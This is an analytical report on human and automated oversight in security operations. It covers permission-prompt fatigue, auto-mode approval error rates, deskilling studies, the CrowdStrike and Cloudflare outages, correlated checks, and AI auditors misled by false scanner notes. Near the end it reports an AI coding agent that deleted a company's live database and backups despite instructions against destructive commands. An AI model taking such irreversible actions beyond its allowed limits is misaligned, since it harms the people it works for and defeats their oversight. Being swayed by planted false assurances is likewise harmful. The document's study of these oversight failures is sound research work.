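To tell whether people really check permission requests, researchers need to know how often they refuse dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which an AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through,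 so requiring their approval as well would have made almost no difference.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is not much higher than the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse, though the comparison is rough because the two groups were different people doing different work.

The decline would be expected if approving had become a habit, though people who click through quickly may also see more prompts. But the testers approved 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue during the session cannot be the main explanation. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have brought the habit with them. They also risked little because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also testing a product meant to replace the prompts.

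An experiment with people working on their own code could separate these causes. Researchers would insert fake dangerous requests at random points and compare how often people refused them with how often they refused harmless ones. Someone who doesn't understand the commands should do badly from the start, while someone who approves out of habit should get worse as prompts accumulate. Researchers could also test people's knowledge by asking them to judge the commands later, with plenty of time. Independent experts could review a random sample of approved requests to estimate how many were dangerous.

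### What happens to the alarms that people no longer see

Limiting the damage an agent can do can reduce the number of prompts. In 2025, Anthropic confined Claude Code to chosen folders and approved internet servers, a technique called sandboxing, and its staff saw 84% fewer prompts. Within those limits, the agent no longer has to ask about each action, but it can still do harm, for example by deleting work in a folder it is allowed to edit.

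The other way is to let software decide which actions deserve an alarm, which involves a tradeoff between false alarms and misses. Anthropic published both error rates for an early version of auto mode. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower model then rechecked whatever the filter had blocked. Together they blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The miss rates are imprecise because they come from 52 real cases.

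If a person had to answer every alarm, the full system could be safer than the fast filter, even though it catches about 83% of dangerous actions and the filter catches 93%. Suppose people act on every real alarm from the full system because it raises so few false ones. The fast filter would then be better only if people also acted on at least 89% of its real alarms, since 0.89 × 93% is about 83%. If they refused only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the fast filter and the person together would stop about 13% of dangerous actions.

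In auto mode, the software usually handles the alarm itself. It blocks the action and Claude looks for a safer way to proceed, so a false alarm typically leads to one more attempt. But when the software misses a dangerous action, the action runs without human approval. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

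An alert filter in a SOC hides the attacks it misses, and so does an agent that closes "safe" emails before an analyst can read them. Analysts see a shorter queue with fewer false alarms, and the queue would look much the same if the filter had also begun to discard real attacks. Analysts' own habits can make this worse because, according to Ndichu and colleagues, developers commonly train such filters on analysts' past decisions. If tired analysts have repeatedly closed one kind of real attack as harmless, the filter may learn to remove it before anyone sees it.

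## Losing the picture and losing the skill

When a triage filter or an AI agent fails, someone has to take over its cases. That person may be out of the loop, meaning they lack a current picture of events. They may be deskilled, meaning they lost an ability they stopped practicing when software took over the work. Or they may never have learned the work, because software was already doing it when they were hired.

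An analyst who struggles during an outage could have any of these problems, and the remedies differ. A good briefing can restore a skilled analyst's picture of the situation within minutes, but it won't help someone who cannot read the logs. The three losses also develop at different speeds, so researchers need different evidence for each.

| Loss | Time it takes | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
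| Being out of the loop | Minutes or hours | A sudden takeover, comparing people who had been doing the task with people who had been watching software do it |
| Deskilling | Months or years | The same people's unaided performance before and after long use of the software, alongside similar people who did not use it |
| Never learning the skill | The whole of training | Unaided tests of newcomers whom researchers randomly assigned to learn with or without the software |

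### Taking over in the middle

Human-factors researchers call losing the picture a loss of situation awareness, which includes noticing events, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what comes next. Suppose an AI agent disconnects two servers and resets a password, then stops working. The analyst who takes over needs to know which servers the agent disconnected, why it did so, and where the intruder is likely to go next.

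Endsley and Kiris tested such a takeover in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants performed a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the system failed, participants had to decide for themselves, and low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

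Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves have to think about where they are and what lies ahead. When a program chooses, they can follow each step without putting the steps together. If Endsley and Kiris are right, telling people to look at the screen more often would not fully solve the problem.

One short experiment is unlikely to erode a skill, so deskilling is a poor explanation for the slower decisions. The result also concerns only speed, and slower decisions may still be correct. In a SOC, a few extra minutes may be harmless when an intruder has been quietly reading email for weeks, but may matter a lot when ransomware is spreading.

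People can also be out of the loop when nothing has broken, because they may not know what the automation is doing. Endsley covers this difficulty in a presentation on air accidents. One example is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, whose crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. An analyst has a similar problem if a colleague has set a response agent to carry out actions and the analyst thinks it only recommends them.

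A log of an agent's actions helps only if the analyst has time to read it. If the agent has taken 200 actions and each takes 15 seconds to understand, the analyst needs 50 minutes to catch up. A short summary would be quicker to read, but if the failed agent wrote it, the analyst would also have to decide whether to believe it.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation regulators have to decide how long pilots can go without flying before they must prove their skills again, so researchers have studied forgetting among pilots for decades. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position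 and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly constantly, but computers now do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew some stretches on autopilot, some by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, and some by hand without it.

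Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the steering display, yet most still flew competently that way. During arrival and approach, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that on autopilot. Casner and colleagues call the weaknesses they saw "rustiness".

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, something none of them practised. Only one got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Nearly all of them could still operate the older radio equipment, but they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

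The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, eight of them at least four times.

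Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation. The errors therefore don't establish that these pilots had once done better. A decline in navigation is likely, since all 16 reported considerable early training in it and the 1971 study found the same pattern using tests before and after. The pilots' errors during instrument failures are weaker evidence of decline, because several false readings at once might confuse any pilot.

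Mind wandering may explain why some pilots in the study did better than others. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who mentally follow the computer's work keep their thinking skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. But the questions measured attention on the day of the test, so the pilots whose minds wandered may have done worse only because they were concentrating less.

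Almost all of a SOC analyst's skill is cognitive. Analysts have to remember where evidence is kept, track what they have ruled out, and notice when sources contradict each other. If the pattern among pilots carries over, these skills will fade without practice, even in people who learned them well. The pilots in the 1971 study had stopped flying altogether, so analysts who still work some cases by hand should lose their skills more slowly.

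### The colonoscopy study

The main evidence that AI itself causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date determined whether an examination used the software. The researchers counted how many of the examinations done without it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

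Before the clinics introduced the software, endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done with the software off. The confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

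Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation. These doctors still did almost half their examinations without the software, and they probably wouldn't forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in effort, closer to complacency than to lost skill. Records of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel might have helped settle the matter, but the researchers had none.

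The patients and the workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with the software on. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

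The results with the software on are another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the patients had been comparable and the software had helped that much, doctors using it should have found adenomas in about 36% of them. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, the software helped much less than in the trials, or the doctors had become less careful even when it was on.

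A few doctors account for much of the result. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop that could easily be chance. Rates also fell further at clinics where they started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones.

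It is also unclear how much harm the missed growths would have done. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), but they are rare enough that the study could have failed to detect a moderate change.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that a decline in several centres and among most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in a later reply to letters about the study, where they called it hypothesis-generating and said that clinical trials must establish whether the effect is real.

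In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish data don't show whether the doctors improved at anything else, so they can't confirm the benefit.

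A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, with each doctor working without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it, and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant.

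This does not refute the Polish study. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have come to depend on it. The margin of error also allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. In addition, the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it by their final test. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may last only while doctors are using AI on their other patients.

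If they are right, a SOC analyst would be most at risk when an AI handles most alerts and leaves the rest to people. The analyst would switch between the two kinds of work all day, as the Polish doctors did. After a few weeks without the AI, the analyst might be back to normal.

According to Scientific American, a 2026 survey found that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in the United States worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The evidence that they are losing skills is much weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* rates the Polish result as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is.

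### Newcomers who never learn

Comparing people's skills before and after software arrives misses the skills they never learned. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) treats the failure to learn a skill as a separate problem, called upskilling inhibition. Trainees learn by handling progressively harder cases under supervision, and may miss that experience if an AI keeps supplying the answers. According to Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* calls such trainees "never-skilled" and also describes "mis-skilled" trainees, who learn an AI's mistakes as facts.

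Shen and Tamkin studied this problem in 2026 among programmers learning with AI. According to ThePrint, which describes the work as an Anthropic study, people who delegated their tasks completely worked faster but learned less. If participants could choose how much to delegate, the comparison may exaggerate the harm, because people who hand over everything may also care least about learning. The finding also applies to complete delegation, not to uses such as writing the code oneself and asking an AI to explain an error.

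Other evidence suggests that AI can be harmless to trainees or even help them. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced endoscopists found a growth in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final performance was about the same as at the start, so the software seemed to do them no lasting good or harm. However, they had each done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, and the phases were many months apart, so ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss.

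*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

The programmers and the endoscopists may have differed because they got different kinds of help. Software that marks a spot on a screen shows the trainee an example, but the trainee still has to examine it and decide what it is. An assistant that writes a whole program can leave the learner nothing to work out. In a SOC, a tool that highlights suspicious lines in a log is like the marking software, while an agent that delivers a finished report is like the programming assistant.

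### What this could mean for security teams

No published study appears to have measured how well SOC analysts work without their tools before and after months of using AI. Bono tested each analyst in a single session. Banstola and colleagues recorded what analysts did with their agent over 13 weeks, but did not test them without it.

Such a study would be feasible. Real attacks are too rare to test people with, so researchers would plant known attacks in copies of old logs and ask analysts to investigate without AI. Suppose analysts catch 80% of the planted attacks at first, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. They would need about 290 attempts in each round, or 29 for each member of a ten-person team, and more if analysts differed widely. They would also need a second team that had not adopted AI, to show whether staff turnover or harder attacks had caused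 the fall.

The concern for new analysts is that they learn on first-line triage, which is also the work that software takes over most readily. If software closes the easy alerts, beginners start with the difficult ones, which is the opposite of the gradual progression that Natali describes.

Yet a filter could also give beginners more useful experience. If one alert in 10,000 is real, an analyst who opens 100 alerts a day sees a real attack about once every 100 working days. If a filter removes 90% of the harmless alerts and keeps all the real ones, the same analyst sees one about every ten days. However, beginners would also see less of what is normal on their network. The analysts in Banstola's study used that kind of knowledge to recognise Cloudflare tunnels as ordinary student traffic.

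Analysts might also learn from language models. An analyst who asks a model to explain a computer command and reads the answer carefully may understand the next command alone. Someone who only copies the explanation into a ticket will probably have to ask again. Retesting analysts without the model could distinguish the two, which counting their questions cannot do.

### When losing a skill does not matter

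Many of the skills people lose are not worth keeping. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, "I no longer know how to read a map, and that's fine." Preserving a skill takes time that people could spend on something more useful.

*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) gives a stronger example, from the surgeon Nabil Chehade. He once worried that colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, but it shows that people can be wrong about which skills they will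 always need. Timing also matters, because patients who had complications before the technology improved still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen.

Some security skills are probably safe to lose. If an agent reliably finds which device held an internet address at a given time, few analysts need to remember how to do it quickly by hand. The case for keeping a skill depends on whether people will need it when the software is unavailable, when an attack is new, or when they check the software's work.

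Security tools sometimes stop working, and an intruder may disable them on purpose. When that happens, skill alone may not help much. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied had 79,000 alerts a day. Spending one minute on each would take over 1,300 hours a day, or about 165 people working eight-hour shifts. No ordinary team could do that triage by hand, however well it had practised. A team would do better with a simple backup filter and analysts who can decide which few hundred alerts to investigate properly.

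Software that recognises known patterns may miss a new kind of attack, and someone then has to reconstruct events from raw records. This is a weaker reason to preserve human skill when the software is one of the newest AI models, which find software flaws that people had overlooked for years. A person will not necessarily handle an unfamiliar attack better than such a model. But an attacker can rehearse against a widely available model more easily than against a person with independent knowledge of the company's network.

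A reviewer needs investigative skill to check the software's verdicts, even when the software is running normally. The pilots in Casner's study noticed odd readings, but many followed the faulty instrument because they didn't compare it with others. An analyst who can no longer investigate an alert may also sense that a verdict is wrong without being able to show why. If the organisation has sensibly decided to drop the check, this reason for keeping the skill no longer applies.

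None of these cases requires every analyst to keep every skill. A company could maintain a small group who regularly investigate by hand, as long as one of them is always on call. It could also hire outside specialists for major incidents, though they would lack the picture when they arrived.

### Practice without the software

Aviation rules assume that pilots' skills fade without practice. US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but after six months' inactivity they may no longer fly on instruments, which demands more thinking. Casner and colleagues say these limits follow from the research on forgetting. Wachter points out that airline pilots must also pass simulator tests every six months, and many airlines let them switch off the automation on ordinary flights to practise.

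Casner and colleagues conclude that flying by hand while following the computer's steering display is probably not enough to keep instrument skills sharp. The security equivalent would be an analyst who writes the report personally but follows the agent's list of what to look up, because practising investigation requires deciding where to look.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that endoscopists have regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. Separate records matter because a good aid can keep a team's results steady while its members' own ability declines. In a SOC, a session with the AI off could both give analysts practice and measure how well they work without it.

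If a SOC switches off the AI on live alerts, people may miss threats that it would have caught. Budzyń and colleagues faced a similar question about whether withholding AI would disadvantage patients. A SOC can avoid most of this risk by having analysts practise on closed cases or copied logs. These also have known answers, so analysts can find out whether they were right, which they rarely can with live alerts. The psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus tells doctors to "do the work first, consult AI second," a rule that would also suit a sample of live alerts.

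Practice can fail if it is too predictable. In Casner's tests, pilots whose regular training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better than those whose training did not. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others. A security team that rehearses the same ransomware scenario every year may become good at that scenario and little else. Exercises should vary the attack, the missing tool and the misleading evidence.

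Teams can rehearse taking over as well. An exercise could start halfway through an incident, after an agent has closed some alerts and disconnected some machines, and leave the analyst to work out what has happened. The analyst would then practise rebuilding the picture, which they don't do in an exercise that begins with the first alert.

Nobody has established how often SOC analysts need such practice. Pilots' thinking skills had faded after four months without flying, so an annual exercise is probably too rare for analysts who otherwise do no manual work. A team could start with two hours a month, a little over 1% of an analyst's time, then practise more or less often depending on whether its unaided scores fall. Skills may sometimes last longer. A 2011 study that Casner and colleagues cite found that anaesthetists kept complex procedural skills for at least a year after one realistic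 simulation.

Newcomers need more than refresher sessions. Casner and colleagues warn that their advice assumes pilots have already mastered the skills, and that it may not hold if future pilots get less basic training. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for trainees to have regular sessions without AI and structured tests of competence. Before giving new analysts an agent, a SOC could have them investigate old cases by hand, working up from obvious false alarms to real intrusions.

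## How one automated error spreads through connected systems

In a cascade, a failure in one part of a system sets off failures in others. Many security tools pass their output straight to other tools, so one mistake can affect thousands of machines before anyone opens a ticket. Even a skilled analyst who understands what is happening can respond too late.

An error spreads when one system's output becomes the next system's input. Suppose a threat-intelligence service wrongly lists a supplier's internet address as malicious. A detection tool then raises an alert about the address, and a response agent blocks the supplier. The tool and the agent both worked as designed, but they relied on the incorrect listing.

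In a correlated failure, several checks fail on the same case because they share evidence, method or trust in each other. A mail filter and an AI reviewer might both look up links in the same reputation service. A phishing site that went up an hour ago has no record there, so it gets past both, even though neither passed anything to the other. An error that does propagate from one system to the next can spread further when the checks that should have stopped it fail together.

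### Tight coupling, and what a person adds

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he called a system tightly coupled when each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to intervene. He argued that if the parts of such a system can also interact in ways nobody foresaw, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually.

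An outage of Microsoft's email service on 12 November 2026 had both features. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a dormant defect in the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but with the defect, the extra load made servers stop responding. The service then automatically redistributed traffic, which would have added to the load on the servers still running. A containment system also failed, according to *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026).

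Requiring a person's approval between two automated steps can help keep an error from spreading. The delay gives an earlier mistake time to become apparent. The person may also have independent evidence, such as knowing that a blocked address belongs to a supplier, and can stop the process. But someone who approves within seconds after reading only the software's summary adds almost no delay or independent evidence.

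### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. The company can send it new detection rules without changing the program. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but it did not release the rules in stages.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one rule crashed Windows. In February 2024, the company introduced a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Testing missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The first four rules sent to customers also accepted any value for that input. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value, so the program tried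 to read the missing input, ran past the end of its data, and crashed the operating system.

An automated validator had checked the rule before release. It was designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs, as the definition said, so it passed the rule. This was a correlated failure, because the rule and the check relied on the same wrong definition. Nobody had tested the finished rule on a real computer or released it to a small group of customers first.

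CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the company's reasons for releasing the rule: a test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of earlier rules. The earlier successes were poor evidence because none of those rules used the field that caused the crash.

CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had reached most of the machines it would crash, which numbered more than 8 million according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, or over 100,000 a minute. Withdrawing the rule did not repair computers that were already stuck restarting, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number to be back online.

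A human reviewer would probably have approved the rule, because a value in the 21st field of a 21-field form looks correct. To find the fault by reading, the reviewer would have had to compare the definition with the program's code, which the developers and testers had failed to do for five months. Loading the rule on one Windows computer would probably have crashed the computer almost at once. Software can run that test as well as a person can, and CrowdStrike's system now tests every new rule.

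### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, it should consider. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and the company's systems sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with attackers (Cloudflare, 2025).

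At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions. The query did not specify which part of the database to read, so with the wider permissions it began to return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most that the software reading it could accept.

The oversized file crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's software, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away many real visitors. Cloudflare's systems had not checked the file before sending it out, and the software that loaded it could not handle a bad file safely. Cloudflare has since promised to treat files it generates as cautiously as files from users.

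Errors began at 11:28, and engineers were investigating by 11:32. The permission change was reaching the database in stages, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This led the engineers to wrongly suspect an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down by coincidence. They were not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30.

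A person reviewing every file by hand would have done 288 reviews a day, nearly all of them uneventful, and would soon have stopped looking carefully. One line of code could have compared each file's size with that of the previous file. A reviewer would have had a better chance of catching the problem at the permission change, which happened once, but would have needed to know that a query in another part of the company depended on the old permissions.

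### Cases from 2026

After a second outage in December 2025, Cloudflare began a programme to make changes to its network safer. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how part of that work caused another outage. Staff had been removing blocks of internet addresses by hand when customers asked, and engineers replaced this with an automatic task. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value blank, so the server returned every customer's blocks and the task began deleting them.

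The task withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, in the 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. Because it worked through the list gradually, people had time to notice. Someone handling one customer's request by hand would almost certainly have questioned an instruction to remove everybody.

That task was ordinary software. Accounts of failures involving AI agents are less reliable. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted a rental-software company's live database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The text of that entry is AI-generated. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands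 unless someone explicitly asked. If these accounts are right, the company lost its backups along with its database because the agent could delete both.

In November 2026, an AI's output appears to have caused failures after people acted on it. Companies were rushing to repair flaws that AI models had found in their software. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched repairs were linked to outages at several large banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. The evidence is still second-hand, and there is no technical report like CrowdStrike's. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, judged that other outages that week were probably unconnected.

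People approved these repairs, but they may have had little information to judge them by. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the approver "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said staff did not always have time to test each update fully, because attackers could exploit known flaws in the meantime. An approver in that position delays the repair somewhat but adds hardly any independent evidence about whether it is safe.

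Some engineers would also have AI respond to failures. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents investigate and repair outages, and call a person only when they get stuck. An agent might have found Cloudflare's bad file in less than two hours, but a mistaken repair would add another automated error to the cascade.

### What a second check is worth

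Organisations often rely on a second check to catch what the first one misses. The chance that a threat gets past both is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose check A misses 5% of threats and check B misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 1% of threats (5% × 20%) get past both checks. If B instead misses 60% of the threats that A missed, 3% (5% × 60%) get past both.

| Of 1,000 threats | B is independent of A | B tends to miss the same ones |
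|---|---|---|
| A misses | 50 | 50 |
| B misses, among those 50 | 10 | 30 |
| B misses, among the 950 that A caught | 190 | 170 |
| B misses in total | 200 | 200 |

Testing B by itself would show the same 20% miss rate in both columns, so separate tests cannot reveal the problem. The correlation between A's misses and B's is only 0.23 in the right-hand column, yet three times as many threats get through as in the left-hand column. B still helps, reducing the misses from 50 to 30.

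Two checks can miss the same threats even when neither influences the other, because some threats are harder to catch. For example, half of all threats might be easy to catch and half hard. A misses 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, while B misses 5% and 35%. Their overall miss rates are again 5% and 20%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both checks miss about 1.6% of threats, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall.

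Trust increases this overlap, as it did in Bono's phishing trial when analysts saw the agent's wrong "safe" verdicts. A second check can also catch more of the threats the first one missed than an independent check would, if its designers target the first one's weaknesses. If B missed only 10% of what A missed, 0.5% of threats would get through.

### AI auditors that accept a tool's assurances

A program can accept another program's output much as a person does. *Trusting the Tool* tested language models that looked for vulnerabilities in code using notes from a conventional scanning tool. The test set had 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The study ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from four vendors.

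The researchers kept the code the same and changed the notes. Some notes were true, and others contained either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing. A model could identify the false notes by reading the function.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Two other models lost 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. After a false alarm, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions, compared with 67% after true notes, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the safety check and find it.

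The model's written answers fit that explanation. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. But when the researchers asked it to verify each claim as a separate task, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, almost the same share as for false alarms. So it could usually recognise a false assurance but often did not check.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 percentage points at first, but on new functions the gain shrank to 8 points and could have been due to chance. Verifying the claims in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. On unseen code, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false. A second model gained half as much, which could also be due to chance.

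The size of the effect in real use is uncertain, because the researchers invented the false notes, tested each function in isolation, and ran most of the models without extended reasoning. But a developer who sees a scanner and an AI auditor both mark code as safe may treat the two results as independent, when the auditor's result partly repeats the scanner's.

### Five approaches that missed the same attacks

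*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* measured overlap directly in alert triage. Its researchers replayed recorded logs from a four-day attack scenario and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Five AI approaches investigated every alert, using the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1. The first made a few searches and then decided. The second chose each search based on the previous result. The third ran three such investigations and took a majority vote, and the last two reviewed their own conclusions before finishing.

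Of the 225 attack alerts, the best of the five approaches missed 40% and the worst missed 70%. All five missed the same 26 alerts. On average, each approach missed about 54%, so if their misses had been independent, at most about 10 alerts would have been missed by all five. The actual overlap was at least two and a half times that number.

Shared tools and a shared model are likely reasons, but the alerts were also very similar. All but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and 20 of the 26 came from one of them. Two of the 26 matched harmless log entries exactly, apart from details such as the time, so their text alone could not distinguish them from harmless activity. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by late 2026, and newer models might miss far fewer attacks.

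The five approaches still differed a great deal in which attacks they caught. Together they caught 199 of the 225 attacks, or 88%, while the best single approach caught 60%. Escalating every alert that any of them flagged would therefore have caught many more attacks but also produced more false alarms.

Having an AI review its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The majority vote missed 31 more attacks than the simplest approach. The AI also often treated an empty search as a sign of safety. Of the 602 misses across all five approaches, 211 came from investigations that had found no records.

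The researchers then built a system in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion without seeing its private reasoning, and a third decides. Again using GPT-4.1, the system missed seven of the 225 attacks and caught 23 of the 26 that every other approach had missed. In a smaller test on 300 of the alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the full system. The reviewers mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one. Most of the improvement in catching attacks therefore seems to have come from a better first investigation, under instructions that treated closing an alert as the riskier decision.

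In a second attack scenario, the system missed one of 20 attacks. The investigating agent had searched too narrowly and found only the original alert. The other two agents worked from the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the investigating agent.

### Limiting the spread

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group first and waits for signs of trouble. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of more than 8 million. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both adopted staged release after their outages. Cloudflare (2026) reports that most changes to its network's settings now go out gradually and are reversed automatically if problems appear. The company says a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic.

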